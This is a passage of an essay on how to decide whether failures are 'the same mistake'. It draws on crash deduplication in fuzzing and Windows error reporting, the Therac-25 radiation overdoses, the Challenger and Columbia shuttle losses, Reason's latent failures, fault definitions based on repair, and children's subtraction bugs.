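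Phenotypes are an unreliable guide to causes. Bolton compares them with the psychologist James Reason's scheme, which classifies errors by what went wrong in the person's thinking. According to Reason, someone who checks their own progress at the wrong moment may leave out a step, repeat one or reverse two, so one cause can produce three phenotypes. An interruption can also lead to an omission, so one phenotype can have more than one cause. Bolton reports that engineers have mostly used Hollnagel's phenotypes to detect or simulate errors, and Reason's causes to work out how to redesign a system. Bolton tries to connect the two in his own taxonomy, which records where in a task a person goes wrong and what information they failed to notice.

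### Stack hashing

Programmers group crashes in a similar way. A program is made up largely of functions, pieces of code that each do one job and can call other functions to do part of it. The computer keeps a list, known as the call stack, of the functions that have started but not yet finished. Each entry is a frame, and the most recent call is at the top. When the program crashes, the stack shows which function was running and which calls led to it.

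Stack hashing turns this list into a signature:

1. Save the call stack at the moment of the crash.
2. Keep the top few frames and discard the rest.
3. Remove details that vary for no useful reason, such as where the program happened to sit in memory.
4. Put what is left through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Equal texts always get equal codes, and different texts almost never do.
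5. Compare the code with those of earlier crashes, and treat a match as a duplicate.

Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, found that some tools keep one stack frame, others three or five, and some the whole stack. Some record only the name of each function, while others add the line number. A few tools compute two hashes, a coarse one that tends to group dissimilar crashes together and a finer one that separates more of them.

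The number of frames can change the result. An invented program, adapted from an example in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018), prints invoices and reminders. One function, `tidy_name`, has a fault that damages some customers' names. It passes them to `layout`, which passes them to `print`, where the program crashes. A second function, `add_title`, has a different fault that also damages names before they reach `layout`.

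| Crash | Call stack, most recent first | Location of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `print`, `layout`, `tidy_name`, `invoice` | `tidy_name` |
| 2 | `print`, `layout`, `tidy_name`, `reminder` | `tidy_name` |
| 3 | `print`, `layout`, `add_title`, `reminder` | `add_title` |

If a tool hashes the top four frames, crashes 1 and 2 get different hashes even though they share a fault, because one began with an invoice and the other with a reminder. If it hashes only the top two frames, all three crashes get the same hash, even though crash 3 has a different fault. Hashing three frames groups the crashes correctly, but only for this program. If a programmer added a function between `layout` and `print`, the top three frames would no longer include the faulty functions, and the tool would group all three crashes together.

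Sometimes even a hash of the whole stack will not include the faulty function. Manès and colleagues describe faults that damage a program's memory without stopping it at once. The program may crash only later, when unrelated code tries to allocate memory. By then the faulty function may no longer be on the stack.

### 595 hashes for nine bugs

Klees and colleagues measured how often such errors occur. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on an old version of cxxfilt, a tool that makes the coded names in compiled C++ programs readable again. Fuzzers look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. In repeated 24-hour trials, the fuzzers found 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt.

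AFL had already discarded the crashes it classed as duplicates, using a signature based on coverage, the parts of the code that an input runs. AFL records each step from one block of code to the next. A crash counts as unique if it includes a step that no earlier crash included, or lacks a step that all earlier crashes shared.

To count the actual bugs, the researchers used the repairs developers made to cxxfilt over the following years. They built 812 versions of the program, one for each change to its source files, and ran every crashing input on every version, about 46 million runs in all. If an input stopped causing a crash after a particular change, they assigned it to the bug that change had fixed, reasoning that one fix removes one bug.

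A crash can also disappear by luck. For example, a program that reads outside its own memory crashes only if it happens to reach a forbidden area. The researchers therefore compiled each version with extra checks that report such errors, and counted a report as a crash. They also read every change that had stopped a crash to check that it fixed only one bug, and split one batch of changes into five fixes.

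The result was nine bugs. Stack hashing with three frames gave 595 hashes for them, about 66 per bug. This total counts a hash once for each bug that shares it, so the number of different hashes is somewhat lower. Coverage did far worse. Excluding 98 inputs that still crashed the newest version, it treated 57,044 inputs as unique, more than 6,300 per bug.

The errors were very uneven, as five of the nine bugs show:

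| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Stack hashing worked perfectly for bug H, since all 568 of its inputs had the same hash and no other bug produced it. Bug B, however, was split across 362 hashes. If the developers had promised that one of those hashes would never appear again, they could have kept the promise while the bug went on crashing the program under the other 361. The amount of splitting doesn't depend only on the number of crashes, because bugs D and E had almost the same number of inputs but D had ten times as many hashes.

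Over-merging was rarer but potentially more harmful. About 16% of the hashes from one bug also came from another. Both of bug G's hashes also came from other bugs, so a developer who kept one crash per hash might have thrown away all the evidence of bug G. If bug G's crashes had appeared after developers fixed one of the bugs that shared its hashes, they would have looked like the fixed bug returning.

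Miscounting can also change the apparent result of a comparison. AFLFast found significantly more "unique" crashes per run than AFL, with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ (the probability of a difference at least that large if the two fuzzers were equally good). When Klees and colleagues counted bugs instead, the difference was small and just missed the usual threshold for significance, with a p-value of 0.066. Of the 32 fuzzing papers they reviewed, seven used coverage to remove duplicates and seven used stack hashes.

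The test covers only one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether others would give similar results. They also concede that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective, and that another observer might have divided some of the fixes differently. But that observer would have to find dozens of bugs in each fix to reach 595.

### Both errors in firmware

*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in firmware, the software built into devices such as drones and door locks. Hardware often interrupts firmware with a signal that makes the processor leave its current task and run a special function. In one example, a fault crashes the program inside that function. If the signal comes slightly later, the program has moved on to a different task, so the call stack is different and a stack hash counts the same fault as two bugs.

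Their example of over-merging comes from a program called Gateway, in which two areas of memory lie close to the same variable. Two separate faults can each make one of these areas overflow and overwrite the variable. The program crashes later, when it uses the damaged value, and it crashes in the same place whichever fault was responsible. A common signature for firmware crashes combines the place of the crash with the place the program was due to return to, so it groups the two faults as one.

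A large number of crashes from one fault can also hide another fault. In tests of firmware for a door lock, one bug caused about 1,600 crashes, and the original researchers reported two bugs in total. Duong and colleagues found a third when they examined crashes from the same fuzzer. Five other evaluations had also missed it, and they think this was probably because there were so many crashes. These cases show that both errors happen in real firmware, but they don't provide an error rate to compare with the figures for cxxfilt.

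### Sorting crashes by the billion

Microsoft had been sorting crashes by their signatures since 1999, as the number of crashes left little alternative. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes Windows Error Reporting, a system that ran on about a billion computers and had collected billions of reports. It sorts the reports into "buckets", with the aim of "one bug per bucket and one bucket per bug". It falls short of that aim when it spreads one bug across several buckets (over-splitting) or puts several bugs in one bucket (over-merging).

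The sorting begins on the user's computer, which normally labels a crash with seven features. They are the program's name, version and build time, the same three details for the component that crashed, and the exact position of the crash within that component. Often the computer sends only this label. If Microsoft needs more information, it can ask for part of the computer's memory, and its servers then apply about 500 further rules. When the paper appeared, engineers were adding about one rule a week.

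Glerum and colleagues divide the rules into expanding ones, which put different bugs in different buckets, and condensing ones, which bring reports of the same bug together. One expanding rule uses the program's version. It separates bugs that appear in different versions, but it also gives a new label to any bug that survives an update. Unless a later rule joins the old and new buckets, the first crash after the update will look like a new bug. Other rules put too many different bugs in the same bucket. Windows XP lacked a function for tracing what a frozen program was waiting for, so the system put every freeze of one version of a program in a single bucket.

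The engineers accepted some over-merging because they expected fixes to expose it. If a bucket contained two bugs and they fixed the more common one, reports of the other would keep arriving and soon stand out. Anyone who treated each bucket as one type of mistake would call these crashes a recurrence, although the first bug had not returned. In slides from the following year, Microsoft (2010) judged that "bucketing mostly works" and included a page on the weaknesses of its rules.

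Newer methods measure how similar two crashes are instead of requiring equal signatures. *TraceSim* (2020) presents one such measure for call stacks. It reports that 72% of crash reports for the IntelliJ Platform, the basis of a family of programming tools, were duplicates. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) compares TraceSim with dedupT, which uses the kind of neural network behind language models. Both methods ranked existing buckets by similarity to each of 100 crash reports. The right bucket was missing from the top ten for 17 reports with TraceSim and 9 with dedupT. A person checking the rankings had to look at 305 buckets with TraceSim and 198 with dedupT.

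In eight of dedupT's nine misses, the first suggestion had the same type of error as the new report, and in six the program had crashed in the same function. The method had found similar-looking crashes that belonged in another bucket. A better measure of resemblance can therefore save much of the sorting work without showing whether two crashes have the same cause.

In *GPTrace*, Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn each crash's call stack and automatic memory-error report into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They add up the lists for each crash, then use a clustering program to group crashes with similar totals. In a test on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs, with 50 known groups, they report that this worked noticeably better than handwritten rules for comparing stacks.

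GPTrace picks out the groupings that score well on statistical measures, then chooses the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues prefer fewer groups because each extra one may mean more work for a person, and because a bug missed now will probably turn up again in a later round of testing. That is sensible for developers who test the same program repeatedly. It would be a poor choice for deciding whether last month's bug has come back, because it accepts some over-merging to save effort.

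### Advantages of going by appearances

Surface grouping is defensible despite error rates like those for cxxfilt, because the alternatives take much longer. A computer can hash a call stack in a fraction of a second. Duong and colleagues, who wrote a separate test to recognise each bug in their firmware, typically needed between 30 minutes and four hours to find a bug's cause, and about half an hour more to write the test. Klees and colleagues could count the bugs in cxxfilt only because developers had spent years fixing them. On the day of a crash, there is usually no fix to compare it with, and the signature may be the only information available.

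Outsiders can also group failures by how they look. During Anthropic's problems in 2025, a user could see Thai characters in the answer to an English question, but not which of the company's three bugs had caused them. Similarly, a patient who gets the wrong medicine or a passenger whose train passes a red signal can describe the failure and count how often it happens, but its cause may lie in records that only the hospital or the railway holds.

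A surface signature is also hard to argue away. Suppose the insurance office had promised Mrs Lind in March not to send her post to the wrong house again. The June letter breaks that promise even though the cause this time was an old list, and to prove it she needs only to show where the letter went. Had the office promised only that the cause would not recur, she would have had to rely on its own account of what went wrong, and it could have found a new cause for every lost letter.

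## Grouping failures by cause and by repair

Causal grouping treats failures as the same when the same fault or condition produced them. To prevent the next mistake, the office needs to know why Mrs Lind's letter went astray, even if she doesn't. Finding the cause takes an investigation, and investigators may find nothing or settle too early on the wrong cause. Both happened with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

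### The Therac-25 accidents

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state-owned company, built the Therac-25, and eleven of the machines were in use in the United States and Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what went wrong from lawsuits, letters and government files.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, which took about 100 times the beam current because a filter absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved magnets into the beam to spread it out for electron treatment, or the target and filter for X-rays. A third position held only a mirror, which staff used with a lamp to line up the patient, and the beam should never have come on there. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a lethal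 dose. An older model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical locks. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

The first overdose happened in June 1985 at the Kennestone cancer centre in Marietta, Georgia. The patient felt a "red-hot sensation", and the hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. The physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. The company's engineers told him it could not, and nobody investigated carefully.

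In July a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators usually did when a treatment paused. The same thing kept happening until the machine shut down after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the malfunction. They suspected one of the three switches that signalled the turntable's position, and found that a single wrong signal could mislead the computer. They changed the design so that it could cope with one failed switch. They admitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, that they only suspected the switch, but they told hospitals that the new system was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner guess that this figure came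 from the failure rate of such switches, in which case it ignored the software.

In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel red stripes on her hip after treatment. The staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. AECL told them that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL had modified the machine in September, and the hospital's physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement in safety, the staff had not believed it could have malfunctioned. They recorded the cause as unknown. At best, AECL's figure for the improvement applied to overdoses caused by a faulty switch, but the hospital took it to cover overdoses of any kind.

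The next two accidents happened three weeks apart in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, with the same operator. Each time she typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up to correct it, returned to the bottom of the screen and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. Both patients died of their overdoses. After the March accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical problem. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated the operator's steps with her until they could produce the message, which appeared only if they edited the prescription quickly.

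The sixth overdose happened in Yakima in January 1987. A patient who should have been given 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and he died in April of complications related to the overdose.

### Two different faults

The overdoses in Tyler came from a timing fault. Once the operator had entered the type of treatment and reached the bottom of the screen, the program began to set the beam and its magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for changes to the prescription throughout, but it checked only while a stored marker showed that the magnets were still being set, and it cleared the marker too early, during the first of several delays. If the operator changed "x" (X-ray) to "e" (electron) after that and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the beam kept its X-ray settings, while another part of the program moved the turntable to the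 electron position.

A second flaw in the code contributed. The program treated the prescription as complete once the cursor reached the bottom line, even if the operator then moved it back up. Leveson and Turner describe separate corrections for the two flaws, so even "the Tyler fault" could count as one fault or two.

The fault in Yakima in 1987 was in a counter. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror to check the patient's position, then gave the "set" command to move it back. While the machine was getting ready, the program ran the same test several hundred times and added one to a stored number each time. The program checked the turntable only if the number wasn't zero. But the number was stored in one byte, which can't hold more than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command at one of those moments,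 and the beam came on with the mirror in its path. AECL corrected the fault by storing the same non-zero number on every pass instead of counting.

The timing fault also existed in the Therac-20, which shared some software with the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, whenever a new class of students began to use a Therac-20, its fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week. The machine then worked normally for months. The physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the same bug that had caused the overdoses in Tyler. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

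Grouping failures by their surface features would separate a blown fuse in Chicago from a death in Tyler, though the same fault caused both. It would probably group the Tyler death with the second Yakima accident, because a massive overdose burned both patients, though the faults were different.

### Three ways to group six accidents

The table groups the accidents by outcome, software fault and missing safeguard. A hardware interlock is a physical device that prevents the beam from firing in a dangerous state, whatever the software does.

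| Accident | Outcome | Known software fault | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennestone, June 1985 | Overdose | Unknown | Hardware interlock |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | Overdose | Unknown | Hardware interlock |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Overdose | Unknown | Hardware interlock |
| Tyler, March 1986 | Overdose | Data-entry timing | Hardware interlock |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Overdose | Data-entry timing | Hardware interlock |
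| Yakima, January 1987 | Overdose | Counter | Hardware interlock |

If the type is an overdose, or an accident on a machine with no interlock, all five accidents after the first were repeats. If the type is the software fault, only the second Tyler accident is certainly a repeat. The three unknown causes could all be among the two known faults, or they could be three new ones. Assuming one fault per accident, the six accidents had between two and five different faults, so between one and four of them were repeats.

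An FDA official, Ed Miller, thought that the counter fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident too. Leveson and Turner believe that a software error was probably to blame, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in Yakima, but they conclude that nobody can determine which one. In both Hamilton and Yakima, the machine ran for five or six seconds and displayed no dose, whereas in Tyler it showed a small dose and "Malfunction 54". However, similar symptoms do not prove a shared cause, because an unknown third fault might have produced the same display.

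AECL may also have had an earlier warning of the timing fault. One of its managers testified that the company had found a "cursor up" problem at Kennestone and another clinic in 1985, and had twice believed it had fixed the software. If this was the fault behind the Tyler accidents, the accidents were a recurrence of a problem AECL thought it had repaired. Leveson and Turner found no way to tell whether it was the same fault.

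### Causes at several levels

Even if investigators had explained all six accidents, causal grouping would not have produced a single list of types. The first Tyler accident had several causes, including these:

1. The program cleared a marker too early.
2. The program had a race condition, which means that its result depended on the exact timing of things happening side by side.
3. The machine relied on software, with no independent hardware to stop an overdose.
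4. AECL's engineers trusted software too much.

A group defined by the early clearing of the marker includes only Tyler. One defined by race conditions also includes the counter fault in Yakima. The lack of independent hardware applies to all six accidents, and too much trust in software was common at other companies too. So when we group failures by cause, we still have to decide how broad a type should be, just as we had to choose among five descriptions of Dr Moreno's missed tumour.

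Leveson and Turner prefer to group failures broadly. They argue that an accident is unlikely to happen again in exactly the same way and that complex software will always have another bug, so a manufacturer that corrects one bug at a time won't make the machine safe. The history of the Therac-25 supports them, since correcting the switches didn't prevent the Tyler accidents, and correcting the timing fault would not have fixed the counter.

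*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) uses a parable to illustrate how people disagree about the right level. An operator types the wrong number and a machine blows up. Many people blame the operator, until others point out that managers and designers created the conditions for the error. The managers reply that they didn't type the number, the designers that they followed the rules of their profession, and someone adds that everyone has deadlines and budgets. Woods and colleagues conclude that attributing an error to a person, team or organisation is a social and psychological process, not an objective, technical one. That seems too strong for the timing fault, which a physicist could reproduce on demand, but more convincing for the decision to call that fault, rather than the missing interlock, *the* cause.

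### Reason's latent failures

The psychologist James Reason made the most influential attempt to organise these levels. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes active failures from latent ones. Active failures have an immediate bad effect and usually come from people such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may not appear for years, until they combine with a local trigger. Designers, managers and regulators are the most likely to commit them. On this definition, AECL's decision to leave out the interlocks would be a latent failure, and the operator's typing of "x" would be an active one.

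Reason compares latent failures to "resident pathogens", germs that live in the body without causing illness until something else weakens the body. He holds that accidents in well-defended systems need several conditions at once, each necessary but none enough alone. Investigators in an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984 identified 387 root causes, slightly more than two per event. Reason calculates that operators initiated only about 8% of the causes. An event with two causes belongs to two causal types, so it may repeat the cause of one earlier event and also the cause of a different one.

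Reason also uses "type" and "token", but he makes the distinction hierarchical. Poor training is a type, and its tokens include time pressure and ignorance of the system. Time pressure is in turn a type whose tokens are unsafe acts. (In Peirce's terms, Reason's middle level consists of narrower types, not tokens.) Correcting a general problem such as poor training could remove a large class of unsafe acts. Reason mocks as "tokenism" the alternative of trying to prevent particular unsafe acts from recurring, when most of them are unforeseeable and some are bizarre.

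The mapping between levels is many-to-many, so the levels don't form a tree. Time pressure, for example, can come from poor training or from bad scheduling. If a hurried nurse gives the wrong dose, we can't tell from the hurry alone whether her mistake belongs with training failures or scheduling failures.

Reason admits that the comparison with germs is "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms are vague. He adds that it would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident. After almost any accident, someone can find a manager who decided to save money. A promise that such a latent failure will not recur therefore means little unless the manager's critics have described it in a way that would let them recognise it before an accident.

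### Challenger and Columbia

The loss of two American space shuttles is the best-known case in which investigators called an accident a repeat because of its organisational causes. Challenger broke apart during its launch in January 1986, after rubber O-ring seals failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during the launch. The physical causes had almost nothing in common, and O-ring failure never destroyed another shuttle after Challenger.

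The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) nevertheless argues, in a chapter called "History As Cause", that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". In both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, the original design didn't allow for the problem. When it first appeared, NASA engineers decided that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and each safe landing then seemed to confirm their decision. Managers were under schedule pressure, budget cuts had weakened the safety staff, and engineers with doubts had to prove that the flight was unsafe. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Diane Vaughan wrote most of the chapter. She calls the gradual acceptance of a known problem "the normalization of deviance".

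The way NASA classified foam strikes helped to hide their danger. It called them "in-family", meaning that new ones were within its engineers' experience. NASA had introduced the label after Challenger to direct more attention to unfamiliar problems, but familiar problems got less attention as a result. Calling a problem a repeat is a reason to worry in most organisations, but at NASA it became reassuring.

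The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also goes beyond the physical cause, with separate chapters called "The Cause of the Accident", "The Contributing Cause of the Accident" and "An Accident Rooted in History". Whether the Columbia accident repeated the Challenger accident depends largely on which of these levels of cause we compare.

The case for calling Columbia a repeat of Challenger is strong, because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same sequence of decisions about two unrelated parts. But the board also recorded differences. Engineers documented growing concern about the O-rings but not about the foam. Thirty-four people discussed Challenger's seals in a teleconference the night before launch, while Columbia's foam was discussed after launch and across several NASA centres. Shuttles also flew 87 missions without a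 major accident between the two disasters, many of them presumably under similar pressures. This type of organisational failure therefore explains why both problems went uncorrected, but it would have been a poor guide to which flight was in danger or which part would fail.

The investigators described the history in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster* quotes Steven Wallace, a board member, as saying "It didn't get fixed last time". Yet the board also found that NASA had made many of the changes recommended after Challenger and that managers had later undone them. Columbia is a repeat on either reading, but the remedy differs. If NASA never fixed the organisational fault, a single fault contributed to both accidents, and NASA would need a better repair. If NASA fixed it and then undid the repair, a new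 fault of the same type developed, and NASA would need a way to preserve the repair.

### Grouping by repair

Repair grouping treats two failures as the same if one change removes both. No one has to decide which cause is the real one, and where people can replay the failures, they can test whether the change removes both. Klees and colleagues used this test to count the bugs in cxxfilt.

The result depends on which repair we choose. AECL and the regulators made or considered several repairs to the Therac-25, and each groups the accidents differently:

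| Repair | Overdoses it would have prevented |
|---|---|
| Correct the data-entry code | Both in Tyler |
| Disable the cursor-up key | Both in Tyler |
| Store a fixed number instead of counting | Yakima 1987 |
| Cut off the beam after one pulse that is too strong | Both in Tyler, Yakima 1987 and probably the others |
| Stop using the machine | All six |

Four days after the second Tyler accident, AECL recommended that hospitals disable the key by removing its cap and taping its contacts open. The fault stayed in the software, but operators could no longer trigger it in the usual way. A repair can therefore group failures correctly even if it leaves their shared fault in place.

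While investigating the Yakima accident of 1987, AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, which the Yakima hospital had not yet received, would have prevented it. Grouped by repair, the Yakima and Tyler accidents would then be the same mistake, even though the software faults were different. AECL had an interest in saying that it already had the solution. The FDA was not satisfied, and in February it demanded a hardware interlock for the turntable in addition to the planned changes.

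We also have to say which failure a repair removes. The protective circuits in the Therac-20 prevented overdoses from the timing fault but did not prevent blown fuses, so they are a repair if we are counting injured patients but not if we are counting interrupted treatments. Leveson and Turner report that Miller made a similar distinction in 1987. He could not be certain that the FDA and AECL had found every software problem, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. His claim could still be true if another bug were found, as long as nobody was hurt.

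If we group failures by the repair that would prevent them, a broad enough repair puts them all in one group. American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25 from February to August 1987. Made early enough, that change would have prevented all six overdoses, but also every underdose, misleading message and interrupted treatment. Counting it as a repair would make all of the machine's failures the same mistake.

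### When repairs overlap

Repair grouping has another weakness, which doesn't depend on extreme repairs. Suppose that a hospital records three mistakes in a week:

- On Monday a tired nurse in a bright room confuses two medicines that come in nearly identical boxes.
- On Tuesday a nurse confuses the same boxes in a dim storeroom. She would have noticed the difference in better light, or if the boxes had been different colours.
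- On Wednesday a nurse misreads the scale on a syringe in the dim storeroom.

Boxes in different colours would have prevented the mistakes on Monday and Tuesday, and a brighter lamp would have prevented those on Tuesday and Wednesday. Grouped by repair, Tuesday's mistake is therefore the same as Monday's and the same as Wednesday's, but Monday's is not the same as Wednesday's, because neither repair would have prevented both.

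In mathematical terms, the relation is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between *a* and *b* and between *b* and *c*, it also holds between *a* and *c*. Without this property we can't use "the same mistake" to sort failures into separate groups. If we write *R*(*f*) for the set of repairs on the hospital's list that remove failure *f*, then

*R*(Monday) = {boxes}, *R*(Tuesday) = {boxes, lamp}, *R*(Wednesday) = {lamp}.

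Grouping by repair counts two failures as the same if they share at least one possible repair. Tuesday's failure shares a repair with each of the other two, but those two have none in common.

If Reason is right about accidents, such overlaps should be common. When an accident needs several conditions at once, removing any one of them prevents it. The accident therefore shares a possible repair with every other failure that needs one of those conditions.

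The hospital can still get separate groups by adopting a further rule, but different rules give different numbers of repeats:

| Rule | Groups | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Assign each mistake to the earliest repair that removes it, with the boxes changed first | Monday and Tuesday; Wednesday | 1 |
| The same rule, with the lamp changed first | Monday; Tuesday and Wednesday | 1 |
| Join all mistakes that a chain of shared repairs connects | All three together | 2 |
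| Group mistakes only if exactly the same repairs remove them | Each one separate | 0 |

Klees and colleagues in effect assigned each crash to the earliest repair that removed it, so their count could have differed if the developers had fixed cxxfilt's bugs in another order or in another way. Joining chains of mistakes into one group leads to over-merging, because two failures at opposite ends of a long chain may have nothing in common. Requiring exactly the same repairs for failures to be grouped leads to over-splitting. This gets worse as the list of repairs grows, because a new repair can divide an existing group but never unite two.

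The hospital could change the boxes and the lamp together and call this one repair, "refitting the storeroom", which would make all three mistakes count as the same. To rule this out, we could count a change as one repair only if no part of it, on its own, would prevent either failure. The refit fails this test because the new boxes alone would have prevented Monday's mistake. AECL's two corrections to the data-entry code would pass if either one alone would still have allowed an overdose like those in Tyler.

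### Defining a fault by relative correctness

Ali Mili and other computer scientists have tried to define a fault through its repair more exactly. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, start from a specification, which states what results are acceptable for each input. The inputs for which a program gives an acceptable result form its competence domain. For programs that always give the same result for the same input, the definitions are:

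- Program *p*′ is more correct than program *p* if the competence domain of *p*′ contains all of that of *p*. It is strictly more correct if it also contains at least one further input.
- A part of a program is a fault if we can replace it with something else and get a strictly more correct program.

They illustrate this with a program that adds up the wrong part of a list. Suppose a shop takes 50 euros on Sunday, 10 on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. The program should add the takings from Monday to Wednesday and get 60, but it adds those from Sunday to Tuesday and gets 80. A programmer could fix it by making it start and finish a day later, or by keeping the days as they are and making it add the next day's figure at each step.

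| Version | Days added | Total | When the total is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sunday to Tuesday | 80 | If Sunday's takings equal Wednesday's |
| Start and finish a day later | Monday to Wednesday | 60 | Always |
| Take the next day's figure | Monday to Wednesday | 60 | Always |
| Both changes | Tuesday to Thursday | 90 | If Monday's takings equal Thursday's |
| Only start a day later | Monday to Tuesday | 30 | If Wednesday's takings are zero |

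Either change produces a correct program, so the original has two faults by this definition, although it needs only one repair. Diallo and colleagues therefore say that it has a fault density of two and a fault depth of one. If a programmer makes both changes, the program again has two faults. Starting a day later without changing the finish is not a repair, because it corrects the result for some weeks but breaks it for others that the original got right.

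This definition depends less on the investigator's judgment than Avižienis and colleagues' definition does, because anyone who accepts the specification can check whether a proposed replacement improves the program. It also excludes repairs that remove one failure by creating another. Switching off the Therac-25 would not count, because the machine would no longer give the correct treatments it gave before. Under this definition, a program can lose a fault and still be wrong, so a later failure doesn't prove that the repair was worthless. To test a repair, the programmer runs the new version on inputs that the old one handled correctly and looks for at least one input on which only the new version succeeds.

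We can't use the definition to tell which fault produced a particular failure. *On faults and faulty programs*, an earlier paper, accepts that there may be more than one way to fix the same incorrect behaviour and that locating a fault involves assumptions about the rest of the program. If one programmer blames the start and finish of the shop's calculation and another blames the step that reads the figures, both are right. Even though they know everything about this very short program, they can't say which of its two faults caused the wrong total.

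The definition also doesn't fully solve the problem of broad repairs. Diallo and colleagues note that every definition of a fault assumes some level of detail, and they allow a fault to consist of several parts of a program. If a fault can consist of all the parts, replacing the whole program with a correct one is a single repair, and every failure has the same fault. Relative correctness also has more than one version, and Mili, Khaireddine and colleagues urge researchers who build automatic repair tools to specify which one they use. Few people outside software have a specification complete enough to apply any of these versions. For example, a hospital can state the right dose for a patient, but not the acceptable response to everything that might happen on a ward.

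When AECL gave its assurance about the Therac-25 after the Hamilton overdose, it conflated two claims, that it had removed a real fault and that this fault had caused the overdose. Relative correctness separates them. The new design could cope with a failed switch and the old one could not, so AECL had removed a real fault if the new design broke nothing that had worked before. To show that this fault caused the overdose, its engineers would have had to recreate the conditions of that treatment and run both designs under them, but they never managed to reproduce the accident.

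## Whether people repeat the same mistake

Investigators can't read a person's thinking the way AECL's engineers could read the Therac-25's program, so to find out whether someone has repeated a mistake, they usually have to infer the thinking from what the person did. Psychologists have done this in great detail with children's subtraction, where every digit is on paper and a teacher can set the same kind of problem again the next day.

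### Bugs and slips

Ben Zeev gives the example of a pupil who writes 63 − 29 = 46 instead of 34. Because 9 is larger than 3, the pupil should borrow a ten from the 6 and take 9 from 13, but instead takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, 3 from 9 and 2 from 6. A pupil who always does this will write 82 − 47 = 45, and a teacher who has noticed the habit can predict both digits.

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton compared such habits to bugs in computer programs. They used "bug" to mean a precisely defined wrong version of a correct procedure. In *Repair Theory* (1980), Brown and VanLehn said that a child has a bug only if the wrong procedure generates the child's answers to an entire test.

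A slip, by contrast, is something the child did not mean to do, such as writing 5 for 7 − 3 but getting the same subtraction right in the next sum. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, points out that experts also make slips, whereas researchers trace systematic errors to mistaken or missing knowledge. The insurance clerk who typed 71 for 17 presumably made a slip.

A pupil with the smaller-from-larger bug still gets 68 − 25 right, because neither column needs borrowing. The bug can cause a mistake only in columns where the top digit is smaller than the bottom one. A teacher who sets a page of subtraction problems without such columns will see no errors from the bug, and so can't tell whether it has gone.

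Using a diagnostic program called Debuggy, researchers analysed the work of thousands of pupils, and VanLehn reports 76 different subtraction bugs. Some are rare, such as always borrowing from the leftmost column, which only six of 375 pupils with bugs did. Other researchers found 68 bugs in adding fractions and several dozen in solving simple algebraic equations.

But many children do not fit the catalogue. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992; a different Burton) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have had bugs that nobody had listed, and others may have made mostly slips or changed their method during the test. So even in this well-studied case, we can't assume that a child who gets subtraction problems wrong is repeating one wrong procedure.

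### The same child with a different bug

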